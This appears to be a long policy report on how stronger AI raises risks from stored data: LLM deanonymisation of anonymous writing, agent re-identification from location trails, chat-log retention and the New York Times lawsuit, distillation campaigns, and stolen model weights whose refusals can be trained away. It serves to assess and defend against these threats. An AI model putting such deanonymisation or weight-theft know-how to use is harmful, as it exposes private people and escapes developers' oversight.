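Recognition depends on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 69% of recent Reddit comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of those by users who had not posted there. It identified the reviewer for 76% of ICML reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and for none by people it rated as unfamiliar. On the public texts, the answers it gave with at least 25% confidence were right 87% of the time, so an attacker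 can tell which answers to trust.

In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, named her from 125 words of an unpublished column and from a college application essay written 15 years earlier. It could not identify friends who had published little, but it sometimes guessed other members of the same circle instead. An employer who pasted in an anonymous complaint might therefore get the name of the complainant's friend.

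The number of people whom models can recognise from their writing is growing quickly. Fable 5.2 identified 31% of users from their Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. Deleting old posts does not help against models that have already learned from them. Desai and colleagues also found that Opus 5.5 could imitate some of the users it recognised so closely that it mistook the imitations for their writing, which suggests that an impersonator could use the same knowledge.

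### What redaction and rewriting achieve

Wen and Li measured how well common defences work. They generated 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people, so they knew whom each one described, and had a range of models try to identify the subjects. They then took a sample of 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified. After names and other named entities were masked, 85.3% of the sample could still be identified by at least one model. The clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job description together with a project and a span of years.

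Removing the phrases that attackers had used worked better, cutting the models' average success rate from 75% to 35%. Replacing true details with false ones worked about as well, but a researcher can hardly use an interview whose facts are wrong. Some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

The newer models were much better at identifying people. On the same sample, before any masking, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 identified 42% of the subjects and GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 identified 95%. The two models are not equivalent products, and the sample favours cases the best models could solve. Still, a hospital or university that tested its redaction in early 2025 would have learned little about how safe that redaction would be a year later. Two of the five most accurate set-ups used open-weight models, which anyone can run without a company's safeguards.

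Having an AI rewrite a text to disguise its style makes the writer somewhat harder to identify. In tests by Desai and colleagues, it reduced Opus 5.5's success rate from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments and from about 41% to 15% on private peer reviews. The rewritten text still contains the writer's opinions and signs of their expertise, which can be as distinctive as their punctuation.

Platforms have more options while the posts are still on their servers. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a shorter account of the work, Lermen recommends limiting how fast outsiders can download user data, detecting scrapers and restricting bulk exports. Lermen also suggests that users ask whether a team of smart investigators could work out who they are from their posts. If so, an AI agent probably can too. Someone who holds a dataset of other people's writing can ask the same question about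 it.

### Locations, faces, voices and genomes

Commercial data brokers sell location records from phones, usually with only the names removed. A study of 1.5 million phone users found that four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of them. To identify someone by name, somebody still has to find out who lives at the address where the phone is kept overnight. In 2007 one researcher tried this for 172 drivers using a free online directory and named about 5%.

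*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) tested whether AI agents could identify people from phone location data. Forty-three volunteers in Switzerland disclosed where they lived and worked, and the researchers simulated three weeks of phone signals around those places. The agents correctly named 18 people and wrongly named one, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes per person. The researchers judged that only 25 of the 43 could be identified from public sources, partly because location data cannot distinguish between residents of a large block of flats.

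The volunteers were not a random sample, and Swiss directories and building registers may have helped the agents. But the trips to shops and restaurants were simulated, so the agents could not draw on the real habits that a purchased location trail would contain. Once an attacker has linked a name to a trail, all of its earlier points show where that person has been.

Photographs can reveal a location even if the file contains no coordinates. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested 14 models on real-world images and found that they had no explicit mechanism for avoiding private clues. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (You, 2026) describes models that infer location from architecture, vegetation and light, and proposes altering images before people share them. In tests, models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 could place fewer than 5% of the altered photographs within a kilometre of where they were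 taken. *Not Where You Think* (2026) uses reasoning models to design a similar defence. Neither defence can protect a picture that strangers have already downloaded.

Searching by face is more direct. Services such as PimEyes let anyone upload a photograph of a stranger and look for other pictures of the same face on the web. A single search may now link an unnamed person in the background of a 2010 protest photograph to a staff page that names them. The search can use the old photograph as it is, provided a newer, labelled one exists.

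Software can identify the speaker in a voice recording by comparing it with named recordings. It can also clone a voice from a short sample and generate new speech in it. A company that kept years of customer calls to train its staff now holds material for impersonating those customers, which hardly anyone would have considered when the recordings began.

Genomes expose relatives as well as the person who gave the sample, as the Golden State Killer case showed. In 2023 thieves used recycled passwords to enter about 14,000 accounts at the testing company 23andMe. They then used the site's feature for finding relatives to copy profile information about 6.9 million people. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and its customers' genetic data was among the assets for sale. A non-profit led by one of 23andMe's founders bought the business. Customers could ask the company to delete their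 data before the sale, but it could not delete the copies the thieves had taken.

People can change some of the details that identify them. They can move house, abandon a username or, with effort, write in a different style, although their old texts keep the old one. Faces and voices change slowly with age, usually too little to prevent a match. Nobody can change their genome, and because children inherit half of it, it can remain sensitive after the person dies. As with fingerprints, anyone holding genomic data should assume that a stolen copy will become exploitable while it can still do harm.

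### Guarantees that do not depend on the attacker

Removing names protects people only if an attacker cannot identify them from the remaining details. Sweeney proposed a stricter rule, k-anonymity, under which each record must match at least k − 1 others in the details an outsider might know. With k = 5, a hospital might replace exact ages with ten-year ranges and shorten ZIP codes until every combination of the two in the data covers at least five patients.

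This still requires the hospital to guess what outsiders might know. If it treats the admission date as private and a patient later mentions it online, the group of five may shrink to one. The rule can also fail without anyone singling out a record. If all five patients in a group have HIV, an attacker who knows that a neighbour is among them learns the diagnosis.

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists introduced in 2006, avoids the guess. It applies to the procedure that produces a result and not to the result itself. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and let M be a procedure with some randomness in it. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

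Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.105. An attacker who thought there was a 50% chance that someone was in the data could become at most 52.5% sure after seeing the output. With ε = 1 the limit is 73%, and with ε = 10 it is above 99.99%, which is no useful protection. The label "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of ε.

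The inequality holds whatever computer or other files the attacker has, a guarantee that no defence based on removing details can offer. Anything someone does with the output in 2040, using tools that do not exist yet, is only further processing of that output, so the bound will still hold.

Differential privacy makes published statistics less accurate. A hospital publishing the number of patients with a certain disease can add random noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, at a scale of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the published figure is off by 10 on average. That hardly matters if the true number is 5,000, but it makes the figure useless if the true number is 8. The privacy loss also adds up. Ten such statistics about the same patients have a combined ε of up to 1, even if they are published years apart.

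Lermen and colleagues write that k-anonymity and differential privacy do not account for attacks by LLMs, because both assume attackers who use direct matching or statistical queries. This is a fair criticism of k-anonymity, but differential privacy makes no such assumption. Differential privacy is unsuitable for publishing individual posts or interviews because noise strong enough to hide whether a particular one was in a collection would destroy its content. It suits totals, averages and some kinds of model training. In training, the guarantee covers a person only if the trainer counts all of that person's posts as one record.

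The guarantee also doesn't protect the original file. A hospital that publishes perfectly protected statistics can still have the underlying patient records stolen. The guarantee doesn't cover conclusions that would have been the same without a particular person's data, either. If a study finds that smokers die younger, an insurer can charge a smoker more whether or not that smoker took part.

### The legal test of anonymity

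The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, applies to pseudonymised data but not to anonymous information. Pseudonymised records have had names and other direct identifiers removed or replaced, but they are still about individual people. Under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. The factors include the cost and time of identification, the technology available at the time, and technological developments.

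A test that depends on cost and technology can give a different result each year for the same file. Thees and colleagues argue that agents that cost a few dollars per target strengthen the case that re-identification is reasonably likely. Their evidence supports this for location trails that include a home and a workplace. The argument would be harder to extend to the Anthropic interviews, where the attacks identified only a small share of participants, although identifying one person is enough to harm them.

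In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for every recipient, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. The case concerned the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, which had passed people's comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The agency, which could connect the codes to names, still had to tell people, when it collected their comments, who would receive them.

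That November the European Commission proposed adding a similar approach to the GDPR, under which information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not realistically identify anyone from it. In February 2026 the EU's data-protection authorities objected that this would narrow the definition of personal data too far. The dispute matters for old files because a rule based only on the current holder's abilities can fail to account for a thief or buyer who is better able to identify people.

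The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, takes a similar approach to AI models. KC and colleagues explain that when the Board assesses whether a model is anonymous, it considers how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model or obtain it through queries. A model that can identify peer reviewers from their prose would have difficulty meeting that standard.

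Under either reading of the law, data can stop being anonymous while it sits in storage. A university might have received coded interview transcripts in 2020 with no realistic way to identify the speakers. Today it may be able to identify them with a few searches. The GDPR would then protect the speakers, including by limiting how long the university may keep the transcripts, even if nobody had opened the file in six years.

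## Logs of conversations with AI systems

An AI company may hold thousands of conversations with the same user, covering several years of their work, health, money and family life, whereas a university with coded interviews usually holds one conversation per speaker.

### What a log contains

An interaction log contains at least the user's prompts and the model's replies. It often includes uploaded files, such as a contract or a photograph of a rash. If the model works as an agent, the log also lists its tool actions (the searches it ran, the files it opened and the commands it gave) and their results. Some systems also store the model's reasoning, which is the text it produces before answering. Companies often show users only a summary of it.

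In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) gave examples of what people share with ChatGPT, including intimate letters to a partner, questions about immigration status and secret trading strategies. A search engine would receive a few words about each of these, while ChatGPT may receive the whole letter, two earlier drafts and an account of the argument that led to it.

The model's replies add information that the user didn't provide. If a user describes joint pain and tiredness, the model may suggest lupus, and anyone who later searches the log for lupus will find this user. A stranger reading the log years later would have trouble telling whether the suggestion was right, or whether the user was asking about a sister.

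Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* describes how much Washington Post reporters learned from a fairly small collection of 93,000 chats. They used software to analyse the 47,000 in English and read only 500 themselves. Their findings included the names of users' children. All the chats came from users who had created public links to them, so typical chats may well be more private.

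### What stronger models could find in old logs

Removing the account name and email address leaves most of this material in place. Researchers have identified some of the people in Anthropic's redacted interviews, and a long chat history contains many more clues to a person's identity than one interview.

Users also paste in drafts that they later publish. If a chat contains the opening of a blog post or scientific paper, anyone with both the chat and the published version can match the two using an ordinary text search. A chat that was anonymous when the company stored it could therefore become identifiable once the draft is published.

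Chats can expose employers as well. In 2023 Samsung restricted its staff's use of chatbots after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. Questions that look harmless individually can also reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a company's lawyer asks about merger rules in Brazil, an accountant asks how to value a chip designer, and a publicist asks for a tactful way to announce job losses. A model that read all three chats might guess that the company is about to buy a Brazilian rival. That guess loses nearly all its value once the company announces the deal, so it may stay sensitive for only a few months. A manufacturing process described in the same logs could stay valuable for decades.

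Most old chats are also hard to read in bulk. OpenAI told the court that it compresses them and moves them offline, leaving only a few details searchable, such as the date. To find every chat that mentions the New York Times, it would first have to decompress billions of them. This practical obscurity weakens as processing gets cheaper.

### The New York Times case

The best-known dispute over such logs began as a copyright case. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for copying millions of articles to build their AI systems. Other publishers and a group of authors brought similar cases, which the courts combined. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it had reproduced their articles.

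On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and the outputs of business customers who use OpenAI's models in their own software. OpenAI had previously kept these for 30 days. For several months, OpenAI therefore kept chats that users had deleted, and most of those users had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

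On 9 October, Wang lifted OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted logs. Willison (2025) noted that logs already saved under the order would remain accessible, and that OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged.

By then the two sides were arguing about how many chats the publishers could examine. The publishers had first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally agreed to 20 million. In October OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats related to the publishers' work. By the publishers' own estimate, those make up 0.001% to 0.006% of chats, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

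The publishers wanted all 20 million chats, and in November Wang agreed. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a US rule that permits some copying without a licence. That defence relies partly on the many uses of ChatGPT that have nothing to do with news, so Wang reasoned that unrelated chats were relevant too. OpenAI pointed out that the Times had cited the confidentiality of reporting when it successfully resisted handing over its own staff's logs from a tool built on OpenAI's models.

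District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Stein found no legal authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of producing evidence. OpenAI had relied on a 2010 appeals court ruling that protected thousands of wiretapped calls. Stein thought chats deserved less protection because users had given them to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI held them legally.

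The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary, deleted and enterprise chats. The sample therefore doesn't include the chats that OpenAI had to save against users' wishes in 2025.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* confirms that the company complied. But Whitford and Rubenfeld's *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (2026) reports that on 15 January Wang called the extent of its redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told it to redo them and redact less. On 9 March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. That made them useful as a record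 of how the older system behaved. The order required the two sides to agree on how to remove identifiers from these logs too (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

In July the publishers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of chats or compressed them into an unsearchable form, and that deletions continued after the preservation order. They also allege that OpenAI had already run searches it told the court it could not run. Much of the supporting testimony is blacked out in the public version. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In August OpenAI accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite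 history’*). As of 2 November, the court had not yet ruled on fair use, the main question in the case (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Which safeguards would survive better re-identification

Stein accepted that three things protected users: the limit of 20 million chats, the removal of identifiers, and a protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with evidence.

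The limit protects every chat outside the sample, however good re-identification becomes, but it protects users less well because each additional chat raises a user's chance of appearing in the sample. OpenAI has tens of billions of logs. Suppose, for illustration, that it had 20 billion and that the sample was random. Each chat would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, and a user with 1,000 chats would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of having at least one selected. Most of those with a chat in the sample would have only one or two there, which would give an attacker much less information than a full history. The March order weakened the limit by adding more than four times as many logs.

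Removing identifiers is the safeguard that better AI threatens most. In its court filing, OpenAI says that its process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but is not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details or source code. Its public account is more reassuring, describing a process intended to remove or mask "PII [personally identifiable information] and other private information". OpenAI had a motive to stress the weaknesses in court because it was trying to block the order, but the filing rests on sworn statements and agrees with the experiments on interviews, in which models could still identify most of the sampled subjects after masking.

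For now, cost limits how many users an attacker could unmask. At $1 per chat, near the bottom of the cost range for identifying Hacker News users, trying all 20 million chats would cost $20 million. If the cost halved every year, it would fall below $20,000 in ten years. An attacker who wanted to identify only politicians or executives could pay far less today by first searching for promising chats.

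Heavier redaction would help protect users' identities, but it can also destroy the evidence, because the details that show what a user was doing with ChatGPT often also identify the user. Techdirt argues that the court demanded the impossible when it ordered OpenAI to hand over the chats both whole and thoroughly de-identified. The January dispute over redactions at least partly supports this argument.

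A lawyer whom the protective order requires to keep a chat confidential today will have the same duty when AI models are much stronger. But the order does not prevent theft, and it still permits the first disclosure. For the latter reason, the appeals court in 2010 found such an order insufficient for the wiretapped calls.

Controlling copies may therefore matter more in the long run than redaction. OpenAI says its access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing data that isn't directly relevant to the case. When the case ends, OpenAI or the court can cut off access to logs on machines with such controls, but not to extracts that somebody has copied off them.

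### How outputs help to train rival models

Chats are also useful to someone with no interest in the users. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts and saves its replies. It then adjusts the student's weights to increase

Σ log p(y | x)

where x is a prompt, y is the teacher's reply, p(y | x) is the probability that the student would give the same reply, and the sum covers all the saved pairs. The student learns to imitate the teacher, and its developer never needs the teacher's weights.

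*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large model R1. Many of the examples included R1's reasoning as well as its answer, so the smaller models could learn the steps. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. Another model of the same size, which DeepSeek trained by trial and error rather than on R1's examples, solved 47.0%.

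In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models without permission. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the agencies described large campaigns to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the six. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

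Sources disagree about how much the campaigns helped. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. One unnamed US official said Washington considered it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A developer can tell from its logs that somebody collected its outputs, but not how good the resulting model would have been without them. Measuring that would require a second version of the model trained without those outputs, which outsiders don't have. DeepSeek's result shows that distillation can greatly improve a small model, but it is weaker evidence that distillation does the same for a company's best model.

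Distillers, who train a model on another model's outputs, normally have to collect those outputs themselves. Someone who stole a developer's logs would get millions of prompts and replies at once, including questions from real users that a distiller might not think to ask. The logs quickly lose their value for distillation, although the medical details users disclose in them stay sensitive. A developer would now gain little from replies GPT-4 wrote in 2023, because it can download a better open-weight model for free. The recent logs of the strongest models therefore need the most protection against distillation.

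Developers often hide their models' reasoning partly to make distillation harder. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October 2026 that researchers at the security company Xint had found a flaw that let them move reasoning data between OpenAI models. OpenAI had meant to keep that data unreadable, and the flaw could have made distillation cheaper. The report does not establish that any rival used it. But fixing such a flaw cannot retrieve data already collected, so developers should plan for the possibility that someone may later find a way to read hidden reasoning.

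### How long developers keep chats

The main developers' retention policies differ. The table gives the retention periods for consumer services in the policies they published in 2025. Companies change these terms often, so users and business customers should check the current version.

| Developer | Ordinary chats | Chats used for training | Flagged chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No separate limit | Longer if security or the law requires it |
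| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 |
| Google (Gemini app) | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 or 36 | Up to 3 years if a human reviewer has read them | As for other reviewed chats |

Anthropic introduced its five-year retention period in August 2025, when it began asking consumers to let it train on their chats. The 30-day period still applied to those who refused. Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account but keeps them even if the user deletes the originals.

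How long a company keeps chats matters because a thief who breaks in once can take whatever is stored that day. If the company receives the same number of chats every day, keeping each one for five years (1,825 days) instead of 30 days leaves about 61 times as many for a thief to take.

Retention rules for agents can differ from those for chatbots. When OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that used a web browser, the company kept deleted chats and screenshots for up to 90 days, three times as long as it kept deleted ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI wanted more time to look for abuse of a new kind of product. But screenshots of someone's bank account or inbox are among the most sensitive things a log can contain.

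Some business customers can get a zero-retention contract, under which the provider processes prompts and replies without storing them. There can be exceptions; Anthropic, for example, may keep the results of automated safety checks. In June 2025 OpenAI said that the court's preservation order, which covered chats that consumers had deleted, did not affect customers with such contracts because the company had no logs of theirs to preserve. The customer's own systems may still store a copy, as may any other company whose software relays the messages.

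### Why developers keep logs

Keeping logs can help protect the public, so Ryan Kriger's response to OpenAI's privacy arguments is too harsh. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, as saying that companies that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data to begin with.

Developers need logs to detect misuse, which is harder to see when it is spread over many accounts. Software can check a single chat within seconds, and the company could then keep the risk score and delete the text. But in February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many could have passed for busy customers. To find the pattern, an investigator has to compare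 accounts over weeks or months. Much of that comparison can use payment details, timing and network addresses, but some requires the prompts.

Investigating an incident requires more detailed logs. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Over the next ten days it worked out what the group had done, banned accounts as it identified them and notified victims. The record of tool actions was vital because it showed which systems the agent had tried to enter. Thirty days of logs might have been enough in this case, but not for a break-in that the victim notices a year later.

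As a rough comparison, rules issued in 2021 required US federal agencies to keep computer security logs for 12 months in easily searchable storage and for another 18 months in cheaper storage. Those logs mostly record events, such as who signed in and which file they opened. An AI developer could similarly keep an agent's list of actions for two or three years and delete the surrounding conversation much sooner. Investigators would lose some context, including evidence of what the user intended.

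A better argument for long retention is that detection improves too. A new safety model could search last year's chats and find a weapons project or a misbehaving agent that older software missed, just as better DNA methods made the Golden State Killer's DNA useful after 37 years. This would justify keeping flagged chats, logs from powerful agents and perhaps a random sample of the rest. It is a much weaker reason to keep everyone's chats, because nearly all of them would contain nothing to find.

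Legal duties to keep logs vary. The EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. These logs record events that may indicate a risk or malfunction, and they need not be full conversations. A lawsuit can require a company to keep full text for years, but only of material relevant to the case. The sanctions motion against OpenAI relies partly on a US court rule about electronic records that a party should have preserved for litigation but did not take reasonable steps to keep. Routinely deleting chats after 30 days is therefore much easier to defend before a company can expect a lawsuit than after.

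Developers want the full text of conversations mainly to improve their models. When Anthropic introduced its five-year retention period, it said that models take 18 to 24 months to develop, and that keeping data for longer makes training more consistent and helps it build better misuse detectors. The development time supports keeping data for about two years. The case for five years, which would cover two or three generations of models, is weaker because how people use AI is changing quickly and old chats are a poor guide to new requests.

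Researchers can study some aspects of how people use AI while exposing much less of what users wrote. For a study of ChatGPT's users, OpenAI removed identifiers from a million messages and had software sort them into categories, and no one on the research team could read the messages. After checking the results, a company can keep the categories and delete the messages.

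## Stolen, leaked and retired model weights

Someone who copies a model's weights gets all of its capabilities at once, whereas distillation captures only some of them. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Nevo, whose team at the research institute RAND devised a scale of security levels for protecting weights. Nevo said that GPT-4 had cost an estimated $78 million to train, while running a language model usually costs less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (word fragments). Besides avoiding the training cost, a thief escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away the model's refusals.

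Leaked weights can gain and lose value within months. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its model LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to copy. The leaked files had become much more useful by mid-March, because a programmer had made the smallest version run on a laptop and a Stanford team with approved access had taught it to follow instructions for less than $600. In July Meta published a better model, Llama 2, for anyone to download, which left little reason to use the leaked files.

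A thief can use stolen weights immediately, so z, the capability arrival time, is close to zero for some kinds of harm. Better elicitation can later increase the harm, while better free models reduce the advantage of having the stolen model. Both changes affect retrospective risk.

### How much more a fixed model can do

METR made an early estimate of the gains from elicitation in 2024, using 195 moderately easy tasks such as programming puzzles and web research. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions succeeded 5% of the time. OpenAI's further training raised this to 30%, an improvement about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then raised it to 38% with better prompts, better tools and more computing time, but this increase was not statistically significant.

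A thief would therefore have gained most by stealing an unfinished model and completing its training, because the developer of a finished model had already made the easy improvements. But METR could only fine-tune GPT-4 through OpenAI's service, whereas a thief with the weights could change anything about the model.

Later work found larger gains, at least for hacking. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) started with an agent built on a free model with 32 billion weights. It solved 58% of a set of security puzzles from a competition for high-school students. With eight hours on a high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36, the researchers raised its success rate to over 81% without using a stronger model or outside expertise.

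The test had only 36 puzzles, and much of the gain came from letting the agent retry after a failure. A thief can keep retrying on a stolen file, but not against a login page that locks the account after several wrong passwords.

Models can also do more when they are allowed to work for longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens a model may use. If n is the number of tokens per attempt, the success rate is about

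S(n) = a + b × log₂(n)

so each doubling of n adds the same b percentage points. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, which makes b about 5.4 points. If the price of computing halved every year, a thief with a fixed budget could afford one more doubling each year and would gain about five points a year without doing anything clever.

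A thief in a hurry could spend more on each attempt. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so another 25-fold increase in tokens would bring the cost to around $250 per attempt. Nobody knows whether performance would keep improving that far. Spending more did help within the range AISI tested, where about 8% of its tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

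However, older models gained less from the extra tokens than newer ones. The elicitation methods of 2028 may therefore improve a model stolen today less than they improve the models of 2028. AISI also notes that the pattern may not hold outside cybersecurity, and that METR's results suggest it does not hold for all software tasks.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

An attacker who can download a better model for free has little reason to use a stolen one. How soon a free model overtakes the stolen one depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

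The research group Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind closed models on average, across many kinds of test. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up once its score was statistically hard to distinguish from the closed model's. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months.

The gap in hacking ability seems to be somewhat longer. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at six to seven months. The best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

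Other measurements give similar results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and the model did about as well on three simulated networks as a closed model from June.

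*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, the model matched the score for overall ability that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By this measure, someone who stole Fable 5.1 on the day of its release would have had it about nine weeks before anyone could download an equally capable model.

These figures may be too low. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

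Even a gap of a few months can mean a big difference in ability when progress is fast. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Cost also favours the free models. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Someone who stole Claude's weights would pay for hardware instead of Anthropic's prices, but running a very large model takes a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

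### A theft at month 0

Suppose a thief copies the best closed model on the day of its release, when it scores 170 on an index like Epoch's. Open-weight models are 6.5 months behind, and new models of both kinds improve by 2 points a month, about as fast as the best closed models rose on the cybersecurity index between March and October 2026. The best open-weight model therefore scores 157 on the day of the theft.

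Suppose better elicitation adds another point a month to every model, old or new. The table compares the two models with and without this improvement.

| Month | Stolen, elicitation unchanged | Best open, elicitation unchanged | Stolen, better elicitation | Best open, better elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 157 | 170 | 157 |
| 3 | 170 | 163 | 173 | 166 |
| 6.5 | 170 | 170 | 176.5 | 176.5 |
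| 12 | 170 | 181 | 182 | 193 |

After a year, better elicitation has made the stolen model 12 points more capable, and so more dangerous. But the thief's lead over open models still ends at month 6.5, because those models gained just as much.

The lead changes only if elicitation helps one model more than the other. Let L be the gap in months and g the number of points by which new models improve each month. If elicitation adds s points a month to the stolen model and o points to open ones, the stolen model stays ahead for

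gL / (g + o − s) months

provided g + o is greater than s. When s and o are equal, this is simply L. If elicitation helped only the stolen model, by one point a month, the lead would double to 13 months. If it added one point to the stolen model and 1.5 to the open ones, the lead would shrink to 5.2 months. AISI's finding that newer models make better use of extra tokens suggests that the last case is the more realistic one.

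A stolen model could stay ahead of open models for much longer in a skill that open developers deliberately leave out. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. That model later matched a closed model from June in AISI's tests, so it evidently kept a good deal of its hacking ability.

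Leaving knowledge of biology out of the training data might work better. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which filtering the data greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, although one attempt with an OpenAI model was ineffective. If most developers of open-weight models filtered their data successfully, a stolen model trained on unfiltered data could remain unusual for years.

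The calculation also assumes that companies will keep publishing the weights of models close to the best. If they stopped, or if governments stopped them, L would grow and old thefts would matter for longer.

### What the timeline leaves out

The most valuable weights may belong to models that nobody outside the company has used. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a thief takes a model four months before any closed model of the same ability reaches the public, those four months add to the usual gap, so the lead in the example grows from 6.5 months to 10.5.

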